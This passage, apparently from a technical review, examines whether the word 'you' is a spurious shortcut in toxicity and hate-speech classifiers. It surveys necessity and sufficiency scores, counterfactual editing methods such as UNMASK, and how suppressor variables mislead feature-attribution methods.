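Joshi and colleagues define a word's spuriousness as 1 − PS. They acknowledge that this makes almost every word spurious, because context can nearly always change a word's effect. It is more useful to distinguish low-PS words that also have a low PN from those with a high PN.

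A director's name in a film review has a low probability of necessity (PN) and a low probability of sufficiency (PS), so it is irrelevant and a classifier should ignore it. "Not" also has a low PS, because adding it to a sentence has no predictable effect on the label, but its PN is often high. For example, "the differential will not grow" contradicts an earlier statement that the differential compounds over time, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. Human readers need the word too, so the classifier is at fault only if it reacts to "not" and disregards the rest of the sentence.

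The role of "you" differs greatly between the two versions of the invented comments. In the original version, comments with the slur are toxic equally often with or without "you". In the variant for insults that need "you", only 10% of comments with the slur alone are toxic. Here we assume that the groups of comments are otherwise alike and that adding either word never makes a comment less toxic.

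In the variant, removing "you" from the 80 comments with both words would cut the number of toxic ones from 64 to 8. Removing it from other comments would change nothing. So 56 of the 91 toxic comments with "you" would become harmless, which makes PN 0.62. Adding "you" to the 585 harmless comments without it would make only 14 of them toxic, so PS is 0.02.

| Word | Version | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|
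| "You" | Slur equally toxic without "you" | 0 | 0 |
| [slur] | Slur equally toxic without "you" | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| "You" | Slur needs "you" | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| [slur] | Slur needs "you" | 0.85 | 0.23 |

The word "you" is irrelevant to toxicity in the first version and necessary for it in the second, yet its z-score is similar in both, at 4.5 in one and 5.4 in the other. In the second version, the slur is no longer sufficient for toxicity because it makes a comment toxic only alongside "you". A low probability of sufficiency (PS) alone is therefore a poor reason to call a word spurious.

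The drawback is that PN and PS depend on labels for comments that nobody wrote. Joshi and colleagues suggest using a language model to make the replacements, but people still have to label the results. The researchers think domain knowledge is often enough to tell whether a probability is high or low.

### What happens when developers balance or erase a necessary feature

Joshi and colleagues tested two common remedies on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled like SNLI. They added "!!" to the end of some pairs as an irrelevant feature, and 90% of those pairs had the neutral label. The necessary feature was word overlap, the share of words in the second sentence that also occur in the first. Overlap is often high when the first sentence implies the second, and replacing a shared word tends to break the implication.

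The first remedy was to balance the data by discarding examples until each label was equally common among pairs with the feature and pairs without it. RoBERTa was then trained on one of these groups and tested on the other. When the feature was "!!", it did about equally well on both. When the feature was overlap, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, even though overlap did not predict the label in the training data. The two groups may require different knowledge. High-overlap pairs often depend on the meaning of a single word, while low-overlap pairs can require facts about the world, such as that northern Canada is cold.

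Balancing can still help with a necessary feature because it gives rare combinations more influence in training. But it doesn't make the classifier stop using the feature, and it shouldn't. After balancing, a simple classifier could detect overlap from RoBERTa's internal representation as easily as before, but "!!" became harder to detect. So if "you" can still be detected in a network's internal representation after an attempt to correct the network, the attempt has not necessarily failed.

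The other remedy erased the feature from the network's representation by repeatedly removing whatever a linear classifier could use to detect it. Erasing "!!" had little effect on accuracy. Erasing overlap took about 300 rounds, and by then accuracy had dropped sharply on high-overlap pairs in which the first sentence does not imply the second, even though a model relying on overlap alone would get these pairs wrong. Joshi and colleagues explain that removing a necessary feature also removes the combinations it belongs to.

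None of this work used toxic comments, and it studied overlap, which is not an individual word. But if "you" is necessary in the same sense, erasing it could remove the network's information about whom an insult is aimed at.

### Identity terms in hate speech

Whether a word is necessary depends on what the label means, and identity terms are a good example. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, looked for words associated with hate speech in posts from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. They scored words and word pieces by mutual information with the hateful label, averaged the scores across the four sites, and had two annotators sort the top 200.

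Annotators judged whether each word was potentially hateful and whether it related to a minority. Ramponi and Tonelli call the potentially hateful words authentic and the others spurious. "Stupid", "kill" and slurs are authentic. Among the spurious words, "Muslim" and "gay" relate to identity, while "people" and "country" do not. Agreement between the annotators (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.69 at first and 0.83 after discussion. "You" is not among the ten highest-ranked words in any category, as expected for such a common word in a ranking by mutual information.

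They then trained BERT classifiers on data in which a single placeholder replaced all the spurious identity terms. The table shows some of the results. The false-positive rate is measured on harmless posts that mention these terms, and F1 is averaged over the hateful and non-hateful classes.

| Trained on | Tested on | False positives, original | False positives, masked | F1, original | F1, masked |
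|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Twitter | 11.0% | 5.4% | 68.8 | 66.7 |
| Twitter | Stormfront | 40.2% | 11.6% | 67.7 | 63.1 |
| Gab | Twitter | 10.0% | 3.2% | 61.1 | 60.2 |
| Gab | Reddit | 29.2% | 15.0% | 64.5 | 65.6 |

Masking lowered the false-positive rate in every combination of sites Ramponi and Tonelli tried, often by half or more, but it usually lowered F1 too. Masking words like "people" and "country" gave mixed results. They describe a trade-off between fairness and robustness, which is how well a classifier performs on data from other sites.

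Joshi and colleagues' distinction suggests a reason for the trade-off. Ramponi and Tonelli define hate speech as abuse directed at a protected group or its members. "I hate all Muslims" fits this definition and "I hate all Mondays" does not, so the identity term is necessary, though far from sufficient. A classifier without access to the term lacks information it needs to apply the label. For toxicity in the sense of rudeness, the group matters less, since "all Muslims are idiots" and "all drivers are idiots" are both rude. "Muslim" could therefore be close to irrelevant in a toxicity classifier and necessary in a hate speech classifier, even if both were trained on the same comments.

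### The case for and against "you"

Whether the association between "you" and toxicity is spurious also depends on how the label is defined. Under the Wikipedia questionnaire, "Bob sucks" counted as a personal attack, just like "you suck". Replacing "you" with a name therefore leaves the label unchanged, and the pronoun is associated with toxicity only because it often appears alongside insults.

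Some early detectors, however, used second-person pronouns on purpose. Chen, Zhu and colleagues observed in *Detecting Offensive Language in Social Media to Protect Adolescent Online Safety* that most offensive sentences in an existing dataset contained both an offensive word and a "user identifier". User identifiers include second-person pronouns, the victim's screen name and other words for people. They argue that "You stupid" is much more insulting than "This game is stupid".

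Their detector, built in 2012, gives strongly offensive words a score of 1 and weaker ones, such as "stupid" and "liar", a score of 0.5. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, then determines which words in the sentence relate to the offensive one. A related user identifier, such as "you", doubles the score, and a related offensive word multiplies it by 1.5. The detector flags any sentence that reaches 1. "Stupid" reaches 1 when it describes "you" but stays at 0.5 when it describes a game. "Thank you" scores zero because it contains no offensive word.

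Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,700 sentences from YouTube comments, 173 of which they had labelled offensive. A simpler method, which flagged every sentence with an offensive word and a user identifier anywhere in it, found 66% of the offensive sentences and raised many false alarms. The full detector found 94%, and 98% of the sentences it flagged were offensive. However, Chen and colleagues defined an offensive sentence as one with a strongly offensive word, or with a weaker one that describes another user. The detector applies almost the same rule, so these figures overstate how well it works.

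Many of the offensive sentences that the simpler method missed were commands, which contain no pronoun. The strongest abuse therefore doesn't need the word "you". "You" matters more with words like "stupid", which people also use about games and videos.

Both sides can be right, because the PN of "you" depends on the replacement. Replacing "you" with "he" in "you are stupid" leaves an insult, while replacing it with "this game" leaves a complaint. The insult depends on the target being a person, and "you" is only one sign of that. A classifier that flags "you are stupid" but not "he is stupid" has learned a real sign of abuse, but one that is too narrow.

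The best argument for using "you" as a sign of toxicity applies only when the word is combined with an insult, as in Chen and colleagues' multiplication. It doesn't justify rating "thank you" as more toxic than "thanks". A positive weight on "you" alone can still help a classifier that misses some insults, though it also causes more false alarms. These may be acceptable if a moderator reads each flagged comment before acting, but much less so if the site deletes flagged comments automatically.

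## Checking whether a flagged word is a shortcut

A word is a shortcut if the classifier relies on it but should not. To decide whether "you" is a shortcut, researchers need to find out whether it changes how people judge a comment and whether it changes the classifier's prediction. They have approached this by matching similar sentences, comparing datasets and editing comments.

### Matching similar sentences

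Wang and Culotta look for pairs of nearly identical sentences where only one contains the flagged word. If the labels in these pairs usually differ, the word probably mattered to the people who labeled the sentences.

They fitted logistic regressions to film reviews, Kindle book reviews, online comments and tweets, and picked the words with the largest weights, between 270 and 366 per dataset. For each sentence s with a chosen word w, they took up to five words on either side of w and represented this context with BERT. They then searched the sentences without w for the most similar context. If s* is the best match, the word's average treatment effect is

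τ = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*),

where N is the number of sentences with w, and y is 1 for a toxic sentence and −1 for a harmless one. For reviews, 1 means positive. The effect can range from −2 to 2.

In the film reviews, a positive sentence containing "it's refreshing to see a movie that" matched a negative one containing "it's rare to see a movie that", which is evidence that "refreshing" matters. A positive sentence containing "under the direction of spielberg" matched another positive sentence with "kevin" in place of "spielberg", so this pair adds nothing to the effect of "spielberg".

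Perfect matching would work well on the invented set of 1,000 comments. If the slur is equally toxic with and without "you", τ is 0 for "you" and 1.4 for the slur. If the slur is toxic only alongside "you", τ is 0.32 for "you" and 1.12 for the slur.

Now suppose that "you" makes no difference, but the search finds no comments that contain the slur but not "you". It therefore matches the 80 comments that contain both words with comments that contain neither. "You" gets a τ of 0.32 again, so a bad match can produce the same τ as a real effect.

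Bad matches are especially likely for "you", because removing it from an insult often means changing other words too, as when "you are an idiot" becomes "he is an idiot". The search also misses any insult more than five words away.

Wang and Culotta therefore combine the treatment effect with other information, such as the average similarity of the matches, the effect in the five closest matches, and the word's original weight. Two people labelled some of the words as spurious or genuine, and a second logistic regression learned to predict these labels. The last column of the table shows how well it did after training on the other dataset for the same task.

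| Dataset | Spurious words | Genuine words | AUC | AUC, trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90 | 174 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Kindle reviews | 119 | 100 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Toxic comments | 40 | 73 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Toxic tweets | 72 | 45 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

For toxic comments, an AUC of 0.82 means that, given one spurious and one genuine word, the method rates the spurious word as more likely to be spurious about four times out of five. That is good enough to decide which words to inspect first, but not to decide whether a particular word is spurious. With only 113 labelled words, the AUC has a margin of error of roughly 0.08 either way.

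Wang and Culotta's method wrongly rated "parasites" as spurious. They attribute many of its errors to genuine words that occur too rarely to have good matches.

The labels are somewhat noisy because Wang and Culotta split comments into sentences and gave each sentence the label of the whole comment. A polite sentence with "you" in an abusive comment would therefore count as toxic. They limited such errors by keeping only sentences with words typical of toxic comments. They report that 97% of the inherited labels were right in a check of 500 Kindle sentences, but they describe no such check for the comments.

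### What happens when the flagged words are removed

Wang and Culotta then removed words from the classifiers, starting with those most likely to be spurious. They measured the effect separately on sentences that the association harms, such as a negative review that mentions Spielberg, and sentences that it helps, such as a positive review that mentions him.

In both sets of reviews, AUC fell by about 20 points on the sentences the association helps. On the sentences it harms, AUC rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and up to 30 for Kindle reviews. Overall performance on these sentences gradually declined because the association helps more of them than it harms. For toxic text, accuracy on the harmed sentences rose by up to 20 points for comments and 30 for tweets.

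The toxicity gains are weaker evidence than they look. The harmed sentences in those tests are all non-toxic and contain a word with a toxic weight, so removing almost any such word, even "idiot", makes the classifier less likely to flag them. A fairer test would compare removing the suspected words with removing words in random order. Wang and Culotta report a substantial advantage over random order for film reviews, but not specifically for toxic text.

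### Comparing two datasets

A second dataset can replace some of the work of labelling words by hand. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, reason that "good" should matter to a sentiment classifier in any kind of review, while "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews. They run one BERT classifier on two datasets and rank the words in each by attention weight, with a penalty for rare words. They then rescale both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, subtract one from the other, and treat a word that scores high in one dataset and low in the other as a possible shortcut.

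This also catches words like "delicious", which are genuine signs of a good review but seldom appear outside restaurant reviews. Wang and colleagues therefore replace each flagged word with synonyms, which should work about as well if the word is genuine, and drop the word from the list if the classifier's accuracy hardly changes. "Bread" stayed on the list. Replacing it with "loaf" in a complaint about a bread container changed the prediction from negative to positive.

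Three crowd-workers judged whether each remaining word determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The table shows the share of the top 50 words that they judged to be shortcuts after each step.

| Dataset | Importance alone | After comparing datasets | After replacing with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

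In the film reviews, nearly all of the improvement came from the synonyms, and comparing datasets did little. In the kitchen reviews, most of the important words were already shortcuts, including brand names such as "Cuisinart". Under the question given to the crowd-workers, a word like "not" counts as a shortcut whenever it doesn't determine the sentiment by itself. By the same standard, "you" would count as a shortcut even if it were necessary for an insult.

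Wang and colleagues also tested a case with a known answer. Earlier researchers had skewed the data for a classifier that distinguishes surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, so that it would rely on gender. Six of the top ten words were gendered, and the top 50 included nine of the twelve gendered words on the earlier researchers' list.

Masking the shortcuts during training narrowed the accuracy gap between men's and women's biographies from 5.5 points to 0.9. But accuracy fell for both groups, from 94.0% to 93.3% for men and from 99.5% to 92.4% for women. A smaller gap is therefore poor evidence of a better classifier unless the accuracy for each group is also reported.

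### Biases that two datasets share

Wang and colleagues did not test toxicity classifiers. The word "you" would probably pass their comparison, because it is a sign of toxicity in both Wikipedia comments and Civil Comments. The word "gay" would probably pass too, even though its association with toxicity is usually spurious.

Ravuru and Srivastava object that the method needs at least one dataset without the bias, and such a dataset is rare when the bias comes from a shared way of labelling. This is a concern here because Jigsaw helped label both collections. People may also attack the same groups on both sites, which would create the same association even with perfect labels.

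A difference in a word's importance between datasets doesn't prove that the word is a shortcut. "You" could matter more on discussion pages, where editors insult each other, than on news sites, where many insults are aimed at politicians. The word would then be a real sign of abuse, but mainly on discussion pages.

Chew and colleagues need no second dataset because they flag words whose nearest neighbours become much more or less toxic during fine-tuning. On Civil Comments, human annotators agreed that five of the top ten flagged words and 43% of the top 50 were spurious, so more than half of the longer list were false alarms.

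The confirmed words include "Canada", but also "witches", "rites" and "pitches". The method scores every entry in the model's vocabulary, however rare in comments, so some confirmed words may affect very few decisions. It did better on film reviews, where annotators confirmed 53% of its top 50 words, compared with 32% for Wang and colleagues' method.

### Editing comments and rerunning the classifier

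Neither matched sentences nor a second dataset shows what a particular classifier would do if a comment did not contain "you". The direct way to find out is to make a counterfactual edit and run the classifier again. UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's automated search, does this after several rounds of filtering:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of comments and suggests patterns as lines of code. On Civil Comments, it made 1,695 suggestions from a sample of 5,000 comments.
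2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and GPT-4o repairs it. After the removal of duplicates and faulty code, 223 patterns remained.
3. The program ranks the patterns that pass the statistical test on both parts of the data by strength of association, frequency and precision, and selects ten.
4. The program checks whether the classifier makes the expected mistakes. For a toxic pattern, it must label harmless comments as toxic more often when they contain the pattern.
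5. GPT-4o rewrites comments to remove the pattern. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without knowing the original label. If the label has changed, GPT-4o tries again.
6. The pattern counts as one the classifier uses if the rewriting lowers the predicted probability by more than 3 percentage points on average and the change is statistically significant.

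The last three steps are needed because a classifier may ignore an association in its training data. On pairs of sentences labelled for implication or contradiction, BERT relied on nine of the ten selected patterns and RoBERTa on only six. The pattern with the strongest association was a word like "always" in one sentence and a word like "never" in the other. It had no clear effect on either model, but that test used only 27 edited pairs, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

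On Civil Comments, all ten patterns passed for both RoBERTa and BERT. The predicted probability of toxicity fell by about 40 points on both models for frequent use of "you", and by 66 and 67 points for derogatory terms.

### How much of the 40 points comes from "you"

A drop of 40 points would be enough to reverse many decisions, but it is only an upper limit on the effect of "you", because GPT-4o tried to remove all the listed patterns from a comment in one rewrite. In the two-word example used earlier to compare scoring methods, removing both words lowers the output by 3 points, although removing "you" alone lowers it by only 1.

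Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time and kept the others. On BERT, nine of the ten patterns passed and only interjections failed. "You" therefore seems to have some effect of its own, but the 40 points don't measure that effect.

An edit meant to change only "you" can change other things. Rewriting "you people never learn" as "some readers may not be aware of this" also removes the contempt, and a milder comment should get a lower toxicity score. Qwen3-32B checks only whether the edited comment is still toxic, not how toxic it is. A graduate-level reviewer found that 49 of 50 edited Civil Comments had kept their label, but this review had the same limitation and covered only five comments per pattern.

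The pattern also involves frequent use of "you" rather than a single occurrence. A classifier might give a high toxicity score to a long tirade addressed to "you" and a score close to zero to "thank you". The 40-point drop does not rule this out.

### Insults and sentiment words in the same test

Since derogatory terms passed the editing test too, passing it shows only that a classifier uses a pattern, not that the pattern is spurious.

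Ravuru and Srivastava argue that their sentiment results support the method. On two sets of film reviews, the statistical tests selected words such as "excellent" and "terrible". Thirteen of these patterns occurred often enough for an editing test, but none passed it. The average change in probability was less than 1 point. They expected this because they regard such words as part of the task.

But the same is true of insults, and removing them had a very large effect. It's also hard to believe that a sentiment classifier makes no use of "terrible". The more likely explanation is that the edits had to preserve the label. If a review is still negative without "terrible", it must express its criticism in other words, which the classifier can use instead. Ravuru and Srivastava told GPT-4o not to substitute synonyms, but the model could still express the same opinion in other ways.

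A comment can still be toxic after all its insults are removed, for example if it politely suggests that a whole group of people should leave the country. If the classifier misses this kind of abuse, its score will fall sharply after the edit. Part of the 67-point drop may therefore be due to the classifier's difficulty recognising polite abuse, and the same could be true of the 40 points for "you".

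### What retraining adds to the evidence

Ravuru and Srivastava also used the patterns to correct the classifiers. They refitted only the last layer, on data in which each pattern was equally common among toxic and harmless comments. They then measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight identity groups and reported the lowest of the 16 accuracies, called the worst-group accuracy. The table shows averages over three training runs with BERT. PMI stands for pointwise mutual information.

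| Patterns used for retraining | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Top ten words by PMI | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| PMI words that passed UNMASK's statistical tests | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| Language model's suggestions without those tests | 65.1% | 89.7% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% | 91.0% |

On RoBERTa, UNMASK raised worst-group accuracy from 55.7% to 72.1%. An earlier study reached 70.1% with BERT using hand-labelled groups, so the automatic patterns did about as well without the labelling.

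The top ten words by PMI were all insults. None were identity terms, although UNMASK found patterns covering six of the eight groups. A developer who looked only at the top of a PMI list would find words the classifier should use and miss both "gay" and "you".

But retraining with these insults also raised the average worst-group accuracy by about 6 points, though the result varied widely between runs. So better worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that the patterns used for retraining were spurious. It is also weak evidence about "you", because all 16 groups are defined by identity.

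The choice of retraining method matters too. Ravuru and Srivastava also tried training the classifier together with a simple model that sees only the patterns. With that method, the PMI words did better than UNMASK, at 69.3% against 66.0%. For all eight groups, the classifier wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments with UNMASK than with the average of the simpler searches, but it also missed more toxic ones.

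### Scoring necessity and sufficiency in a classifier

A single number from an edit can't show whether a word triggers the classifier by itself or only in combination with others. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives each word two scores, one for necessity and one for sufficiency. These scores describe the word's effect on the classifier's prediction, whereas Joshi and colleagues used the same terms to describe its effect on the correct label.

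To measure the necessity of "women" in "I hate women", Balkır and colleagues replace "women", sometimes along with other words, and count how often the prediction changes from hateful to harmless. To measure its sufficiency, they keep "women", replace other words, and count how often the prediction stays hateful. Both measures give more weight to versions with fewer changed words.

A language model writes the replacements, up to seven tokens at a time. Balkır and colleagues trained it only on harmless text, because a model trained on all kinds of comments might complete a sentence about women with an insult, and the classifier would then be right to flag it. The replacements are varied but not always fluent, especially when many words change at once.

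They tested six BERT classifiers, trained on three datasets labeled for either hate speech or general abuse. The test sentences came from HateCheck, a collection of short examples for finding faults in hate speech classifiers. The table shows some of the results, with each classifier named after its dataset. The scores come from openly hateful sentences, and the last column shows how often the classifier flagged neutral or positive sentences about the same group.

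| Classifier | Word | Necessity | Sufficiency | SHAP | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | "women" | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 2% |
| Vidgen, hate | "women" | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 36% |
| Vidgen, hate | "Muslims" | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 82% |
| Founta, abuse | "Muslims" | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | "Muslims" | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 22% |

The last two classifiers have nearly the same SHAP score for "Muslims", but one flags more than three times as many harmless sentences as the other. Sufficiency reflects this difference. Across all twelve combinations of classifier and word, the share of harmless sentences flagged has a correlation of 0.95 with sufficiency, 0.76 with SHAP and 0.62 with LIME. These correlations were calculated from the published averages.

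The sufficiency score for "Muslims" is computed by keeping that word and filling the rest of the sentence with harmless text. This is almost the same as testing harmless sentences about Muslims, but nobody has to write them by hand.

Low necessity indicates a different problem. The Founta classifier for abuse, which had the lowest average necessity for the two words, flagged 37% of angry sentences about objects, such as one about not being able to stand cauliflower. It relied on the anger and gave too little weight to the target. It also flagged 72% of abusive sentences aimed at individuals, as a classifier trained to detect all abuse should.

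For "you", high necessity could be acceptable, but high sufficiency would be a fault, because "you" with harmless text around it is not abusive.

### Testing a whole dataset at once

Scores for single sentences don't show how often a classifier ignores context. Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* for a broader feature, negative descriptions of protected groups. Half of their 280 test sentences were hateful, such as "[group] are disgusting". The other half were objections to such statements, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting."

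They plotted accuracy against every possible decision threshold and subtracted the area under this curve from 1. When half of the sentences are hateful, the result simplifies to

½ − ½ (average score of hateful sentences − average score of harmless sentences).

The result is 0 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for one that gives both kinds of sentence the same average score. A classifier trained on Jigsaw data got 0.40, one trained on Civil Comments got 0.41, and one trained on TweetEval, a collection of tweets, got 0.50. Even for the best of the three, the average scores of hateful and harmless sentences were only 0.20 apart.

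Nejadgholi and colleagues also developed a test that doesn't need labelled sentences. They find the direction in the network's internal representation that distinguishes texts with the feature from random texts. Then they move the representations of ordinary tweets slightly in that direction and measure how much the abuse score rises. The average rise was 0.15 for the TweetEval classifier, compared with 0.01 for random directions. For the Jigsaw classifier it was 0.04, no more than for random directions.

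The TweetEval classifier did worst on both tests, but the results for the other classifiers didn't fully match. The Civil Comments classifier did about as well as the Jigsaw one on the labelled sentences, but its average rise was significantly larger than for random directions. Nejadgholi and colleagues recommend using the scores only to compare classifiers, and warn that a good result doesn't mean a classifier has no faults.

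### A procedure for "you"

A developer who finds "you" near the top of an importance list could proceed as follows:

1. **Compare similar comments.** Group the training comments by length and by whether they contain a known insult. Within each group, compare the share of toxic comments with and without "you". If the difference disappears, "you" was only standing in for insults or short comments.
2. **Read the exceptions.** If "you" still predicts toxicity among comments without a known insult, read some of the toxic ones. They may contain misspelt insults that belong in the vocabulary, or threats that a word list can't capture.
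3. **Edit harmless comments.** Take a few hundred harmless comments and change only "you", for example from "can you check this?" to "can someone check this?" Have people confirm that the tone is the same. In the same comments, replace another common word as a control. If the changes in score have a standard deviation of 10 points, 100 edited comments are enough to estimate the average to within about 2 points. A clearly larger drop for "you" than for the control means that the classifier uses the word where it shouldn't.
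4. **Edit insults.** Change "you are stupid" to "he is stupid" and to "this game is stupid". The score should stay high for the first and fall for the second. If it falls just as much for both, the classifier is relying on the pronoun instead of on whether the target is a person.
5. **Count changed decisions.** Find out how many harmless comments are flagged with "you" and not flagged without it. A drop of 5 points makes no practical difference if the scores are far below the threshold.
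6. **Correct the classifier and test it again.** Add short, blunt but harmless comments with "you" to the training data. Then measure both the false alarms and the missed abuse on new comments, including some from another site. If the false alarms fall only because the classifier now flags less of everything, raising the threshold would have done the same job.

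## What an importance score does not show

The procedure for "you" starts with a word near the top of an importance list. Even when the scores are calculated correctly, a word unrelated to toxicity can rank high, and a word that affects many decisions can be missing from the list.

### A weighted word can be unrelated to the label

Suppose a classifier gets two numbers for each comment. The first, x₁, counts all the slurs in the comment, and the second, x₂, counts only those inside quotation marks. If the writer uses s slurs in earnest and quotes d slurs from someone else, then

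x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

A comment is toxic only if the writer uses a slur in earnest. Let s and d each be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common.

| Comment | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, quotes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless, quotes a slur | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toxic, quotes nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toxic, quotes a slur | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Half of the comments with a quoted slur are toxic, and so are half of those without one, so x₂ alone doesn't help predict the label. The slur count alone can't separate the two kinds of comment with x₁ = 1. But x₁ − x₂ equals s in every row, so a linear classifier with weights 1 and −1 makes no mistakes. The quotation count gets as large a weight as the slur count because it cancels the noise that quoted slurs add, which makes it a suppressor.

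Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used the same equations to warn brain researchers in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In one example, x₁ is a sensor that picks up both a brain signal and the heartbeat, while x₂ is a sensor that picks up only the heartbeat. In another example, the best linear classifier gives the uninformative sensor twice the weight of the informative one, with the same sign.

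Deleting the quotation marks from a harmless comment that quotes a slur changes x₂ from 1 to 0 and raises the classifier's output from 0 to 1. This is reasonable, since the slur now looks like the writer's own. A score of −1 for the quotation marks therefore correctly describes their effect on the output, but it does not show that quotation marks are typical of harmless comments.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) includes a variant with x₁ = s − d, which needs weights of 1 and 1. So in principle, "you" could get the same score as a slur without being associated with toxicity. That probably doesn't fully explain its score, because "you" is associated with toxicity in both of the large comment collections. The paper also warns that a high score for a protected attribute, such as gender, doesn't prove that the model predicts from it. The model may only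 be using the attribute to remove its influence on other features. A high score for "gay" is ambiguous in the same way.

### Scoring words by their covariance with the output

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues proposed a remedy for linear models, the activation pattern, which replaces each feature's weight with the feature's covariance with the model's output, divided by the output's variance. In the example, the output equals s, which has a variance of 0.25. The covariance of x₁ with the output is also 0.25, and that of x₂ is zero because quoted slurs are equally common in toxic and harmless comments. The activation pattern is therefore 1 for the slur count and 0 for the quotation count.

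They tested this on 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors each, where they knew which sensors carried the signal. The weights of a logistic regression without a penalty correlated only 0.44 with the true pattern. A ridge penalty raised this to 0.76, while the activation patterns reached 0.96 or more. A penalty therefore helps, but the weights still can't be safely read as a list of informative features.

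The drawback is that activation patterns also credit words that merely occur together. Take the 1,000 invented comments and a classifier that uses only the slur, with an output of 0.8 if the slur is present and 0.1 if it is not. The covariance between "you" and the slur is 0.08 − 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.045, and the variance of the slur is 0.09. Multiplying both by 0.7, the difference the slur makes to the output, gives

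- 0.7 × 0.045 = 0.0315 for "you", and
- 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.063 for the slur.

The classifier ignores the word "you", yet "you" gets half the slur's score. The two words' scores are also their covariances with the label. Haufe and colleagues point out that for ordinary least-squares regression, activation patterns always amount to such covariances, computed for one feature at a time. They acknowledge that features tied to a correlated process will also show up, but they don't consider this an error, since those features do depend on the signal.

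Looking at both a word's weight and its covariance with the output is useful for a toxicity classifier. A word with a large weight and no covariance is probably a suppressor. If a word has a covariance but no weight, like "you" here, it only occurs alongside words that the classifier uses.

### Which methods credit a suppressor

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the scores that common methods give in a problem with two features. The first feature is the label plus noise. The second is only noise, which has a correlation of c with the noise in the first. The best classifier gives the second feature a weight of −c × s₁/s₂ times the weight of the first, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in each feature. For the values in one of the paper's plots (c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8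 and s₂² = 0.5), this multiplier is −1.01, so the two weights are almost the same size.

Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score. So do methods that delete a feature, shuffle its values among the examples, or search for the smallest change that reverses the decision. A counterfactual edit can therefore show that a classifier uses a word, but not that the word was associated with toxicity in the training data.

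Activation patterns give the suppressor a score of zero, as do methods that compare the model's average output among real examples with different values of the feature. In the quotation example, this average is 0.5 whether or not a comment quotes a slur. Scores from these methods reflect the correlations in the data, while scores from the other methods depend mainly on the model.

Whether a score for a suppressor is an error depends on what "important" means. Wilming and colleagues require an important feature to be statistically associated with the label. If scores should instead be faithful to the classifier, a score of zero for the quotation marks would be the error, because the classifier needs them. The association requirement also excludes a word like "wasn't" in Eisenstein's balanced grammar, which affects sentiment without predicting it. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their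 analysis covers only a linear problem and that real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the label.

### Attempts to remove the false credit

An activation pattern has one value per feature for the whole dataset, which is too coarse for a neural classifier. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) therefore introduces PatternLocal, which computes a pattern for each input. PatternLocal first fits a simple linear model around the input, as LIME does. It then calculates each feature's covariance with the linear model's output over real training examples, giving more weight to those near the input.

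They illustrate it with three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The label depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so neither predicts it alone. The best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. At s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2, the gradient is 2 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and −1 for the suppressor x₃. If d has a variance of σ², the covariance of x₃ with the linear model's output is

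2σ² − 1σ² − 1σ² = 0,

so PatternLocal gives x₃ a score of zero.

This calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, so it needs a wide neighbourhood. In a very small one, the weighting largely removes the correlations between features, and x₃ gets some credit again. In tests on artificial images and brain scans with artificial lesions, PatternLocal gave less false credit than the other methods tested. It has two drawbacks for toxicity classifiers. It needs training data, which users of a commercial service don't have, and it relies on covariance, so it can credit words that only accompany an insult.

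Another approach is to remove the correlations before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of doing this with 16 scoring methods on small artificial images. The three best raised the scores' average accuracy almost to the level for uncorrelated data, but the benefit varied between scoring methods. The approach also requires training a new classifier on the altered data, so it can't explain one already in use.

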